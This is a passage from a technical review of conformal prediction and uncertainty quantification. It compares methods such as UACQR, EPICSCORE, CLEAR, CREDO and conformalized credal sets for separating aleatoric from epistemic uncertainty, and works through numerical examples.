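Averaged over many inputs, the size of a conformal prediction set is a fair measure of total uncertainty. This fits the way the score adds noise and error together, and Dewolf describes the general purpose of conformal prediction as aggregating all uncertainty. At a single input, set size can be a very poor measure of total uncertainty, as with the line at x = 1 and the cat with the clipped coat.

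A second reading is that set size mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. Walls and colleagues expect this because a classifier outputs a single list of class probabilities, which cannot represent uncertainty about those probabilities. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* that the classifiers usually used with conformal prediction can represent aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty.

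A mathematical argument also supports the aleatoric reading. The best possible prediction sets use the true probabilities, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) relates their average size to the entropy of the true outcome given the input. If the true probabilities are known, set size depends only on aleatoric uncertainty. Hagos and Lundström also cite a 2024 result by Correia and colleagues that the size of ordinary conformal sets gives an upper bound on this entropy.

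But an upper bound can be far from the true value. If a set of two labels always contains the outcome, the entropy of the outcome is at most 1 bit, but it is 0 for a photograph that everyone would recognize as a cat. The intervals for the noise-free curve are 0.95 wide even though there is no aleatoric uncertainty. A model's errors raise the threshold even if the model cannot represent epistemic uncertainty.

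Hagos and Lundström tested whether set size measures aleatoric uncertainty, using four image collections, eight networks and three conformal methods. About five to fifty people had labeled each image, depending on the collection. They compared the number of distinct labels each image received with the size of its prediction set. The rank correlation was usually weak or very weak, and occasionally moderate. Set size usually correlated strongly or very strongly with the entropy of the network's own probabilities.

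The number of distinct labels is a crude measure of ambiguity, because one careless answer among fifty counts as much as a real split. Annotators gave at least two labels to 56% of the CIFAR-10 test images, most of which are not very ambiguous. However, the correlations were also generally weak when Hagos and Lundström used the entropy of the human labels, which they could do for two of the collections. They left out empty sets, which may have removed some of the most uncertain images. I think the results suggest that set size closely follows the model's own probabilities and reflects the true ambiguity only as far as those probabilities do.

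Walls and colleagues compared set size with a Bayesian uncertainty estimate when classifying radio galaxies into three types by shape. They asked astronomers for extra labels because the types are often hard to tell apart. Their Monte Carlo version of conformal prediction repeatedly draws the calibration labels from the astronomers' votes, so their disagreement can influence the threshold. The resulting set sizes correlated only weakly with the total entropy from a Bayesian neural network trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

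They suggest that the two measures capture fundamentally different aspects of total uncertainty. The weak correlation also has simpler explanations. The measures came from different networks, galaxies had fewer than five labels each on average, and a nonempty prediction set drawn from three classes can have only three sizes. A weak correlation between two imperfect measures does not show which kind of uncertainty either one captures.

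### Full and split conformal prediction

A third reading compares the size of the split conformal sets used so far with the size of full conformal sets. Full conformal prediction puts all the labeled cases into training and takes these steps for each new input:

1. Give the new input a candidate label.
2. Train the model on all the labeled cases plus this one.
3. Score every case with the resulting model.
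4. Keep the candidate if its score is within the threshold set by the other scores.

Full conformal prediction adds the new case to the training data with a candidate label, retrains the model, and repeats this for every possible label. The coverage guarantee is the same as for the split version, because when the candidate is the true label, training treats the new case exactly like the others. The method requires a separate round of training for every label of every new input, which means 10,000 rounds for a thousand photographs and ten classes.

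Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, link the difference in size between full and split sets to the variance of a Bayesian posterior. They define formability as the rise in a label's predicted probability after the model trains on the new input with that label. Let w be the probability of the label before this training and w⁺ the probability afterward. Under exact Bayesian updating,

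Var(p_h) = w · (w⁺ − w),

where p_h is the probability that parameter setting h gives to the label.

For the coin of unknown bias, the probability of heads is 1/2 before any tosses and 2/3 after one head, so the formability is 1/6. Multiplying this by the initial probability of 1/2 gives 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The formula also gives the earlier variances of 0 for a fair coin and 1/4 for a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed.

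The proof uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weight of each setting h by p_h/w. The new probability is therefore w⁺ = E[p_h²]/w. Substituting this into the right side gives E[p_h²] − w², which is the variance of p_h.

This is another form of the earlier identity for two tosses, but here the second label is hypothetical. The calculation recovers the spread of the model's belief but, unlike real pairs of labels, can't test whether that spread is right.

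Formability affects the size of a full conformal set because a label whose probability rises easily with training can cross the threshold for inclusion. Suppose the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.20 for a new photograph, and a label needs 0.30 to enter the set. If training on the photograph labelled "fox" raises that probability to 0.35, "fox" enters the set, even if the animal is a cat. If many similar photographs in the data keep the probability down to 0.22, "fox" stays out. Training also changes the other scores, and therefore the threshold, usually by less when the new input is far from the data.

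A second effect works in the opposite direction. Full conformal prediction also trains on the calibration cases, so the model is usually more accurate and the prediction sets can be smaller. The difference in set size between full and split conformal prediction combines both effects, so a difference of zero can mean that they cancel out.

### What the experiments found

Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 photographs and on CoraML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. With few calibration cases, the full sets were larger than the split sets. The difference shrank as the calibration set grew or as the researchers reduced the number of input features, and eventually the full sets became smaller than the split sets. The theory predicts this because a model with more data and fewer features is harder to fit to a wrong label.

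Training on the calibration cases and then computing the threshold from those same cases, without adding the new input, gave coverage well below the intended 90%. It was about 57% on CoraML with 50 calibration cases and 49% on CIFAR-10 with 100. The model had overfit the calibration cases, so the threshold was too strict for new ones.

Zargarbashi and colleagues simulated three overlapping classes to test whether formability responds to epistemic uncertainty alone. As they moved the classes together, more labeled cases fell around a point midway between them, where each class was always about equally likely. The entropy of the model's prediction there stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the variance estimated from formability fell from 0.276 to 0.061.

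They then kept the classes in place and moved the test point away from the data, to where the true class was practically certain. The entropy was 0.99 there and 0.92 at the midpoint, where the class was random. The variance estimate was 0.37 far from the data and 0.17 at the midpoint, so it separated the two cases much better than the entropy did.

On real images and citation networks, the estimate detected the model's errors about as well as the best existing methods. When language models answered multiple-choice questions, the entropy of the prediction did better than the estimate, although the researchers had to replace retraining with a rough approximation. The difference in set size did poorly on all three kinds of data. It records only whether each label enters or leaves the set, which loses most of the information in the continuous change in probability.

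The theory assumes exact Bayesian updating and a score based on the label's probability. The practical version retrains one network for each label and assumes that training finds the best parameters. When Zargarbashi and colleagues switched to a score that sums the probabilities of the more likely labels, split conformal sets were smaller than full conformal sets in every setting they tried. They have not derived a similar decomposition for that score.

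The result therefore does not make the size of an ordinary split conformal set a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it suggests a way to distinguish the first two photographs. Training on a new label should barely change the prediction for the blurred animal, which resembles many training cases, but could greatly change the prediction for the hairless cat.

The clipped cat is still difficult because a confident mistake gets a low score, no matter how easily the prediction would change. A label with probability w can have a variance of at most w(1 − w), so the sum of the variances over the three labels cannot exceed 0.06 for the clipped cat, compared with 0.55 for the hairless one.

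The difference between the full and split intervals doesn't reflect misspecification either. If we fit a line to 10,000 points on the noise-free curve and then add the true outcome at x = 1, the prediction there moves by only about 0.0003. The two intervals would be almost identical, and both would miss the outcome.

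## Conformity scores that include an epistemic estimate

Split conformal prediction gave the blurred animal and the hairless cat the same set because its score did not measure epistemic uncertainty. Several methods now add an epistemic estimate to the score, usually the disagreement within an ensemble, and most of them can keep the coverage guarantee. Many build on conformalized quantile regression (CQR; Romano et al., 2019), which already adapts its intervals to the noise.

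### Widening every interval by the same amount

CQR predicts a band instead of a single number. For 90% coverage, the modeler estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcome at each input. The loss for the upper quantile is 0.95 per unit of error when the outcome lies above the estimate and 0.05 per unit when it lies below, so the average loss is lowest when 5% of outcomes lie above the estimate.

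The true quantiles would give 90% coverage at every input. The learned ones contain errors, so CQR calibrates them with the score

max(q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x)),

where q_lo and q_hi are the learned quantiles. This is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the band, and it is negative inside. If the band runs from −1 to 1, an outcome of 1.3 scores 0.3 and an outcome of 0.2 scores −0.8. The calibration cases give a threshold t in the usual way, and the final interval runs from q_lo(x) − t to q_hi(x) + t.

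The correction t is the same at every input, but the errors in the estimated quantiles vary. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2023) points out that the estimates are often worse where training data are scarce or the quantiles change quickly. A constant correction that gives the right coverage on average is then too large where data are plentiful and too small where they are sparse.

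Suppose the learned band runs from −1 to 1 at two inputs. The first resembles many training cases and the second only a few. An ensemble's quantile estimates have a standard deviation, or spread, of 0.1 at the first input and 0.5 at the second. Suppose also that the outcomes are Gaussian around 0, and that covering 90% of them requires an interval with a half-width of 1.16 at the first input and 1.8 at the second. Two in three cases are like the first.

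| Correction | Half-widths | Coverage at each input | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.4 | 1.4 and 1.4 | 95% and 80% | 90% |
| 1.6 times the spread | 1.16 and 1.8 | 90% and 90% | 90% |

An older variant, CQR-r, multiplies the correction by the width of the band. That would change nothing here, because both bands are 2 wide. Rossellini and colleagues object that the width measures noise, which the band already includes. In a medical study, for example, a group with few patients might have a narrow range of outcomes. CQR-r would then give that group a small correction, even though the model's estimates are least certain there.

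### Scaling the correction by disagreement

Rossellini and colleagues propose uncertainty-aware CQR (UACQR) in two versions. UACQR-S, where S stands for scaling, has four steps.

1. Train several quantile models, for example on random resamples of the training data.
2. Average their estimates to get the band, and record the spread of the estimates at each end.
3. Score each calibration case by its distance outside the band, divided by the spread at that end.
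4. Find the threshold t, and widen the band at each new input by t times the spread there.

An outcome of 1.3 now scores 3 at the first input and 0.6 at the second. A threshold of 1.6 gives the intervals in the second row of the table.

The scaling works because the band already accounts for noise. If we instead predicted a mean of 0 at both inputs and made the whole half-width a multiple of the spread, we would need a multiple of about 10 for 90% overall coverage. The half-width would then be 1.02 at one input, which is too narrow, and 5.08 at the other, which is far too wide. Rossellini and colleagues note that the best scale for a mean prediction may have to combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

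UACQR-S can also go wrong if the original band covers too much. The threshold is then negative, and the band shrinks most where the models' predictions differ most.

UACQR-P, where P stands for percentile, uses the ensemble's sorted estimates as the possible ends of the interval. Suppose five models estimate the upper quantile as 0.86, 0.93, 1.00, 1.07 and 1.14 for the first input and as 0.29, 0.65, 1.00, 1.35 and 1.71 for the second, and the lower-quantile estimates are the negatives of these. Calibration chooses one rank for all inputs. Even the highest rank, with half-widths of 1.14 and 1.71, covers only 89% overall, just short of the 90% target, so the method returns the whole real line at both inputs. A larger ensemble makes this less likely.

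Rossellini and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data whose mean, sin(x⁻³), oscillates rapidly near x = 0. The training data are scarce there, and the noise is small. They ran 150 trials, each with 100 cases and a neural network that overfit. To save computation, they measured disagreement between the network's predictions after successive rounds of training, on the theory that networks learn difficult regions last. CQR and CQR-r covered far too few outcomes near 0 and too many elsewhere. Both versions of UACQR covered close to 90% of outcomes throughout.

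The gains on real data were smaller. Nobody knows the true coverage at each input in real data, so Rossellini and colleagues used the interval score, which adds a penalty for missed outcomes to the width of the interval. For 90% intervals, missing an outcome by one unit adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. With random forests as the quantile models, UACQR-P had the best score on seven of nine data sets, beating CQR by up to 9%. UACQR-S never beat CQR by more than 1.5%. The researchers explain that random forests often cover close to 90% before calibration, so UACQR-S has only a small correction to scale.

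### Modeling the scores themselves

Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) present EPICSCORE in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*. The method works with any conformity score and uses a Bayesian model to predict what scores to expect at each input.

1. Train the main model and choose a score, such as |y − f̂(x)|.
2. Divide the calibration cases into two groups. Fit a Bayesian model to the scores in the first group, with x as its input.
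3. Average this model's predictions over its posterior. The result is F(s | x), the predicted probability that a case at x scores at most s.
4. Replace each score in the second group by F(s | x), and find the threshold t among these new values.
5. For a new input, keep every outcome whose value of F is at most t.

Since F is a percentile, a threshold of 0.9 puts the ends of the interval at the 90th percentile of the predicted errors at each input. For the two inputs above, the half-widths would be 1.16 and 1.8 if the model of the errors were correct. If F were overconfident and calibration raised the threshold to 0.93, they would be 1.28 and 1.98.

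EPICSCORE accounts for epistemic uncertainty by averaging over the posterior. If the Bayesian model is certain that the errors at x are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the 90th percentile of their absolute size is 1.64. If few scores are available nearby and the model considers standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 equally likely, the 90th percentile of the averaged distribution is 1.92. A model that was certain of a standard deviation of 1.17 would also give 1.92, so EPICSCORE does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

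This matters more in classification, where EPICSCORE adds up the posterior-averaged probabilities of the labels that the original classifier ranks at least as high as the candidate. Cabezas and colleagues argue that the sets grow in sparse regions because all the labels tend to have low probabilities there. But the hairless cat and the blurred animal had the same averaged probabilities, so if the original classifier also ranks the labels in the same order for both photographs, they get the same set, however much the models disagree about the cat.

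For regression, Cabezas and colleagues compared three Bayesian models of the scores on 13 data sets, with 50 random splits of each. The best was a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout. Applied to CQR's score, it reduced the interval score by 24% on wave-energy data and 14% on house prices. It was slightly worse than plain CQR on two data sets, one about schools and one about medical spending.

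### Separate weights for noise and ignorance

UACQR-S calibrates only the epistemic correction, not the band's own width, which is a problem if the band is much too narrow everywhere. Suppose both bands in the example ran from −0.5 to 0.5. The upper end would have to rise by 6.6 times the spread to reach 1.16 at the first input, but by only 2.6 times the spread to reach 1.8 at the second, so no single multiple is right for both.

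Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, use two weights, which make the half-width

γ₁ · aleatoric(x) + γ₂ · epistemic(x).

With γ₁ = 2 and γ₂ = 1.6, the narrow bands give exactly 1.16 and 1.8. CLEAR finds the weights in four steps.

1. Train an ensemble and take its median as the prediction. The distances from the median to the ensemble's outer quantiles are the epistemic estimates.
2. Train quantile models on the errors the prediction leaves. The distances from their median to their outer quantiles are the aleatoric estimates.
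3. For each of about 4,000 ratios λ = γ₂/γ₁ between 0 and 100, find the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on held-out data.
4. Keep the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, which is equivalent to the interval score.

Azizi and colleagues tested 95% intervals on 17 data sets, with ensembles of 100 models trained on resampled data. They rescaled every method's intervals to the same coverage on the test data. Intervals based on the epistemic estimate alone were then 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and intervals from ordinary quantile regression were 28.3% wider. When they trained the quantile models on the prediction's errors, as CLEAR does, the intervals were only 3% wider, so most of CLEAR's advantage over ordinary quantile regression came from a better estimate of the noise. The epistemic term still helped to make the intervals wide where they needed to be, since the quantile loss was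 9.4% higher without it.

In the simulations, intervals based on noise alone covered too little in sparse regions. Those based on ensemble disagreement alone were too wide there and covered slightly too little where data were plentiful. CLEAR came close to the intended coverage in both regions. *JUCAL* extends the joint calibration to classifiers.

### Comparisons between the methods

UACQR-P did much worse when other researchers tested it. In the EPICSCORE experiments, which used boosted trees, it had the worst interval score of seven methods on 12 of 13 data sets. On the house-price data, its score was 37% worse than CQR's, whereas Rossellini and colleagues had found it 6% better with random forests. They had warned that their methods suit models with high variance and low bias, so the change of base model probably explains part of the reversal.

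CLEAR outperformed both versions of UACQR on 14 of its 17 data sets. UACQR-P returned infinitely wide intervals in one of ten runs on a data set on buildings' energy efficiency. Azizi and colleagues also quote EPICSCORE's results on three data sets, which are from about 1.3 times to more than twice as bad as CLEAR's. That comparison is weak, because the EPICSCORE tests used different base models, less of the data for training, and 90% intervals instead of 95%.

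A newer method, CREDO, starts from a credal set and then calibrates it. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with CQR, UACQR and EPICSCORE on 12 data sets, measuring how wide the intervals are on unusual inputs relative to ordinary ones. The table gives this ratio for four of the data sets.

| Data set | CQR | UACQR-P | EPICSCORE | CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
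| Red wine quality | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| House prices | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| Electricity | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

CQR gave narrower intervals to the unusual inputs than to the ordinary ones on six of the 12 data sets. Either CREDO or a variant that accounts for local data density had the highest ratio of interval width at unusual inputs to width at ordinary ones on eight. A higher ratio isn't necessarily better, because the right value depends on how noisy the outcomes are at the unusual inputs. By interval score, the density-aware variant beat EPICSCORE on eight data sets and lost on four.

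These results come from researchers testing their own methods against competitors, and CREDO shares two authors with EPICSCORE. The studies also use different base models. The results are therefore stronger evidence for adding an epistemic estimate than for any ranking of the methods.

### What calibration guarantees

The guarantee of marginal coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the epistemic estimate, because its proof works for any score, good or bad.

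Suppose the ensemble had its spreads backward, 0.5 at the familiar input and 0.1 at the unfamiliar one. Calibration would then give a multiple of about 1.73. The half-widths would be 1.87 and 1.17, and coverage would be 99% at the familiar input and 72% at the unfamiliar one. Overall coverage would still be 90%, but coverage at the unfamiliar input would be lower than the 80% from CQR's constant correction.

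The proof requires that the calibration cases play no part in designing the score, so EPICSCORE divides them into two groups. By default, CLEAR chooses the ratio λ and the weight γ₁ on the same cases, so it has no finite-sample guarantee. Azizi and colleagues describe a "conformalized" version that restores the guarantee by using separate cases for the two choices. They still recommend the default because it lets each choice use more data and its coverage stayed close to the target in their experiments.

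The EPICSCORE and CLEAR papers also prove that coverage at each input approaches the target as the amount of data grows without limit, if the methods' estimates converge to the truth. CLEAR's epistemic term and EPICSCORE's epistemic uncertainty about the scores both vanish in that limit. The theorems therefore don't establish how well either method handles sparse data, and the evidence for that comes from the simulations and benchmarks.

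A good epistemic estimate can also maintain coverage when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose that, after calibration, the unfamiliar kind of input becomes twice as common as the familiar kind. CQR's overall coverage falls from 90% to 85%, while the intervals scaled by the correct spreads still cover 90%. The conformal guarantee applies to neither method here because the calibration and test data are no longer exchangeable, so the scaled intervals' coverage depends entirely on the estimate.

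### Whether the weights measure each kind of uncertainty

CLEAR's weight γ₂ corrects the scale of the epistemic estimate as well as weighting it, so a large γ₂ does not by itself mean a lot of epistemic uncertainty. If an ensemble's spread is ten times too small at every input, calibration makes γ₂ ten times larger and the intervals stay the same. Azizi and colleagues instead use the ratio of the weighted terms at an input, γ₂ · epistemic(x) to γ₁ · aleatoric(x), which they consider meaningful when both estimates are reliable up to a constant factor.

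They tested the idea on house sales in Ames, Iowa, by changing the number of features and the amount of training data.

| Training data | Features | Epistemic term ÷ aleatoric term | Ratio of weights, λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Two | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| All | All | 7.7 | 14.5 |
| Half | All | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| One-fifth | All | about 250 | 100 |

The ratio moves in the right direction, since removing features makes prices less predictable from those that remain, and removing training data increases epistemic uncertainty. But the changes are implausibly large. With all the features and data, the aleatoric term accounts for roughly 11% of an average interval of about $56,000, or about $6,400. With a fifth of the data, its share is about 0.4%. Discarding training data can't change the noise in house prices, so the aleatoric term should stay at about $6,400, which would make the average interval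 about $1.6 million wide. The ratio λ = 100 is also the largest value in the search grid for the main experiments, so the search may have stopped at its limit.

More likely, CLEAR shifted weight away from a poor aleatoric estimate. Azizi and colleagues present this as a strength, since one estimate can compensate when the other fails. It makes the intervals more robust, but a large epistemic term can then mean either that epistemic uncertainty is high or that the aleatoric estimate is poor.

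Sometimes the data cannot determine the weights. At the weather stations with ten readings each, the epistemic standard deviation was always the noise standard deviation σ divided by √10, or 0.316σ. A weight of 1 on the noise and 1 on the epistemic standard deviation therefore gives a half-width of 1.316σ at every station. Weights of 1.316 and 0, which attribute all the uncertainty to noise, give the same half-width, as do weights of 0 and 4.16, which attribute it all to ignorance. Coverage and loss are therefore also the same for all three pairs.

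CLEAR's formula adds the epistemic and aleatoric terms directly, which isn't how independent uncertainties combine, even when both estimates are correct. Their variances add, so combining an epistemic standard deviation of 0.1 with a noise standard deviation of 1 raises the total by 0.5%, whereas direct addition would raise it by 10%. Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that adding the terms directly is a specific choice.

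CREDO divides its interval into three parts instead of fitting weights. The first is the average width of the bands that individual posterior draws predict, which it treats as aleatoric. The second is the extra width of an envelope around most of those bands, which it treats as epistemic. The third is the conformal correction. CREDO is more cautious because it doesn't attribute this calibration error to either kind of uncertainty. On several of the 12 data sets, the epistemic share was clearly higher for unusual inputs, as it should be, although its true value was unknown.

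### Collapsed estimates and wrong models

Epistemic collapse does no harm here if it shrinks the spread by the same factor everywhere. Spreads of 0.01 and 0.05 give the same intervals as 0.1 and 0.5 because the multiple rises from 1.6 to 16. But the spread still has to rank the inputs correctly. If it becomes the same for every input, UACQR-S turns into CQR. If it becomes smaller on unfamiliar inputs, as it did in some of Fellaji and Pennerath's image classifiers, the result resembles the example with the spreads reversed.

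The density-aware variant of CREDO tries to correct such estimates by measuring how far an input lies from its nearest training cases. Cabezas and colleagues designed it partly because tree-based models can make flat, overconfident predictions outside the range of their data. In sparse regions, the variant discards fewer of the extreme posterior draws, which widens the envelope. But the envelope can widen only as far as the draws disagree, so keeping more of them has no effect if they all agree.

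A wrong model causes a different problem, because its errors may be only weakly related to the spread. If we fit a straight line to the noise-free curve y = x², the posterior standard deviation is smallest at x = 0 and twice as large at x = 1. Scaling the score by this standard deviation gives the following 90% intervals.

| x | Actual error of the line | Half-width, constant | Half-width, scaled by the spread |
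|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.477 | 0.32 |
| 0.577 | 0 | 0.477 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.477 | 0.645 |

The scaled interval is wider at x = 1, where the line's error is largest, but only because that point is far from the center of the data. It still misses the outcome there, and now also misses at x = 0. It is wider at x = 0.577, where the line is exactly right, than at x = 0.

CREDO's three parts would not reveal the error either. If the line has a learned Gaussian noise term, the model's 90% half-width is 0.490, with a tiny part labeled epistemic and the rest aleatoric. The conformal correction is −0.014. A reader would conclude from these labels that the outcome is noisy and the model is well calibrated, although there is no noise.

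*ConformaDecompose* (2026) looks for epistemic uncertainty in the calibration step instead. It compares the interval from all the calibration cases with intervals from cases near the new input, and treats the width that this local calibration removes as epistemic. At x = 0.577, local calibration would correctly remove most of the width. At x = 1, the nearby cases all have errors of about 0.67, so local calibration would remove no width and the method would count the line's largest error as irreducible.

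EPICSCORE handles this kind of error better because it learns from held-out scores, which include the main model's bias. On the curve, a flexible model fitted to the scores would estimate them as near 0 at x = 0.577 and near 0.67 at x = 1, and the intervals would adjust to match. They would then cover the error, although EPICSCORE would not label it as epistemic. This requires enough calibration cases near each input, and Cabezas and colleagues note in the CREDO paper that EPICSCORE can need large calibration samples. Where calibration data are as scarce as training data, the width depends on the Bayesian score model's assumptions about regions without data.

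## Conformal prediction with sets of distributions

An interval from EPICSCORE or CLEAR is a set of outcomes, so it can't show how uncertain the probabilities of those outcomes are. A credal set can, because it is a set of probability distributions. For example, a credal set for a coin might contain every distribution with a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.7, without treating any of them as more likely than the others.

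### Measuring a credal set

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) measures the uncertainty in a credal set using distances between distributions. The measures are simple for a coin whose probability of heads lies between a and b.

- Epistemic uncertainty is half the width, (b − a)/2.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is a range. Each bias in the set has its own chance that the better call is wrong, and the range covers all of them.
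- Total uncertainty is the worst-case chance of a wrong call when the forecaster picks the safer call, which is the smaller of 1 − a and b.

| What the forecaster knows | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The bias is between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The bias is between 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

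The aleatoric part is a range because the forecaster doesn't know which of these coins she has. She would have to favor some biases over others to give a single figure, and a credal set lets her avoid that.

This epistemic measure has two of the properties that Wimmer and colleagues wanted: it is highest under complete ignorance, and it stays the same when the set moves without changing shape. But credal sets are usually convex, so a set that contains two distributions also contains every mixture of them. A forecaster who knows that a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed therefore gets the same set of probabilities of heads, 0 to 1, as one who knows nothing about the coin. Her aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0 to 0.5, although the outcome of tossing either coin is certain.

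The measure also depends only on the most extreme predictions. If four models predict 0.5 and a fifth predicts 0.9, the set is as wide as if the five predictions were spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. González-García and colleagues acknowledge that one badly calibrated ensemble member can distort the result.

Older measures use entropy. The total uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set, and subtracting the lowest entropy gives an epistemic part. For a coin with a bias from 0.3 to 0.7, the epistemic part is 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits. It is the same for biases from 0.3 to 0.5, a set half as wide. Another epistemic measure, the generalized Hartley measure, extends a count of the remaining possibilities. For a coin, it equals the width of the set, which is 0.4 bits for biases from 0.3 to 0.7. Subtracting this from the total of 1 bit leaves 0.6 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, even though every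 coin in the set has an entropy of at least 0.881 bits.

Measures obtained by subtraction also did poorly in practice. Shaker and Hüllermeier discarded the most uncertain predictions of random forests and measured accuracy on the rest, and both measures obtained by subtraction ranked the predictions badly. González-García and colleagues ran a similar test on 59 data sets with at most ten classes. Averaged over rejection rates, accuracy was 86.8% with their epistemic measure, 87.1% with the Hartley measure and 79.5% with the entropy difference. Their measure took 0.004 seconds per test set, while the Hartley measure took about 9 seconds because computing it requires going through every subset of the classes.

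### Whether a set represents ignorance better

Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* that a forecaster who knows nothing about a coin's bias can keep every value from 0 to 1 in her set, whereas a forecast of 1/2 would make her look like someone who knows the coin is fair. The set also avoids both earlier objections to the uniform distribution, because squaring the bias leaves the range 0 to 1 unchanged and the uniform distribution is reserved for a forecaster who knows that all biases were equally common in the bag.

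A Bayesian can reply that her second-order distribution already distinguishes the unknown coin from the fair one. Unlike a set, it can also represent a bias of 0.5 as more credible than one of 0.3.

Learning is a bigger difficulty for credal sets. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe credal inference as replacing the single prior with a set of priors and updating each one. If the set contains every possible prior, the forecaster never learns anything. One prior is so concentrated around a 0.01 probability of heads that 50 heads in 100 tosses barely move it, and another is just as concentrated around 0.99, so her forecasts still range from almost 0 to almost 1.

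The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this by limiting the strength of the priors. For a coin, it includes every prior equivalent to s imaginary tosses, however they divide between heads and tails. After k heads in n real tosses, the forecast probability of heads ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, it ranges from 0 to 1 before any tosses, from 1/3 to 1 after one head, and from 0.490 to 0.510 after 50 heads in 100 tosses. The modeler still has to choose s, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

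The narrow range of forecasts, from 0.490 to 0.510, means that the choice of prior now hardly affects the forecast. It doesn't mean that the coin's bias lies in that range. After those 100 tosses, a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior would give only about a 16% chance that it does.

### Calibrating a set of distributions

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) treats the whole label distribution as the outcome and uses conformal prediction to build credal sets that contain the true distribution at a chosen rate.

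1. Collect inputs with known label distributions, and train a classifier on some of them.
2. Score each remaining input by the distance between its predicted and actual distributions. One choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any group of labels.
3. Find the threshold t in the usual way.
4. At a new input, keep every distribution within t of the prediction.

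Suppose t is 0.2 and the classifier gives the blurred animal probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.05 for fox. The credal set then includes probabilities from 0.30 to 0.70 for cat, 0.25 to 0.65 for dog and 0 to 0.25 for fox. If t was chosen for 90% coverage, such sets contain the true label distribution for at least 90% of inputs on average, provided the data are exchangeable.

The method needs several labels per input, because a single label doesn't reveal a distribution. Javanmardi and colleagues used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They had 3,113 sentence pairs and set aside 500 for calibration and 500 for testing. Average coverage matched or exceeded the target.

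Even 100 annotators give only an estimate of the true distribution. If the true split between two labels is even, the observed share has a standard deviation of 0.05. The guarantee therefore applies to the observed shares. Javanmardi and colleagues prove that it extends to the true distribution if we add a bound on the noise to the threshold and calibrate at a stricter error rate. With two labels and 100 annotators, the observed share is within 0.11 of the true one at least 95% of the time. For 90% coverage, we would calibrate at an error rate of 5.3% instead of 10% and add 0.11 to the threshold.

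With one label per input, label noise makes the credal sets too wide to be informative. For example, a perfect forecast of 1/2 for a fair coin is 0.5 away from every observed toss, so the credal set has to run from 0 to 1. In simulations, Javanmardi and colleagues found that coverage almost always held even with one label, and that the threshold shrank as they added more labels per input.

A more basic weakness is that the threshold is the same at every input. The hairless cat, which is unlike the training data, had the same predicted probabilities as the blurred animal, so it gets the same credal set and the same epistemic uncertainty, 0.2. The result is worse for the clipped cat, which the model called a dog with probability 0.97. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, part of the region within 0.2 of the prediction is cut off. The clipped cat's epistemic uncertainty is therefore only 0.115,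 the lowest of the three, although the model gets this photograph most wrong. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, also uses one calibrated radius for all inputs.

Javanmardi and colleagues describe a second score that allows the size of the credal set to vary. The model predicts a Dirichlet distribution over label distributions, and the credal set contains the label distributions whose density is high enough relative to the peak. A flatter Dirichlet gives a larger set. The training data contain label distributions, which Bengs and colleagues found missing from ordinary data. But this training doesn't force the Dirichlet to be flat at inputs unlike any in the data.

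### Bernoulli prediction sets

Someone who has to act may prefer a short list of labels to a set of distributions (a credal set). In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi and colleagues convert credal sets into such lists. Suppose the probability of cat is known to be between 0.6 and 0.7, dog between 0.3 and 0.4, and fox between 0 and 0.1. Then {cat, dog} contains the true label with probability at least 0.9, whichever distribution in the credal set is correct.

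Their Bernoulli prediction set includes each label k at random, with probability b_k. Its expected size is the sum of the b_k, and its coverage under a label distribution p is Σ p_k b_k. The method chooses the b_k that

minimize Σ b_k, subject to Σ p_k b_k ≥ 1 − δ for every p in the credal set.

If an ensemble's predictions span the credal set, checking the constraint for each member is enough, because every other distribution in the set is a weighted average of the members. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

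Suppose one model gives cat a probability of 1, and another gives cat 0.8 and dog 0.2. Their average is 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, so a method that uses only the average would return {cat} for 90% coverage. If the second model is right, that set has only 80% coverage. The linear program always includes cat and includes dog half the time, which gives 100% coverage under the first model and 90% under the second. If both models had predicted 0.9 and 0.1, the program would have returned {cat} alone, so their disagreement raises the expected set size from 1 to 1.5.

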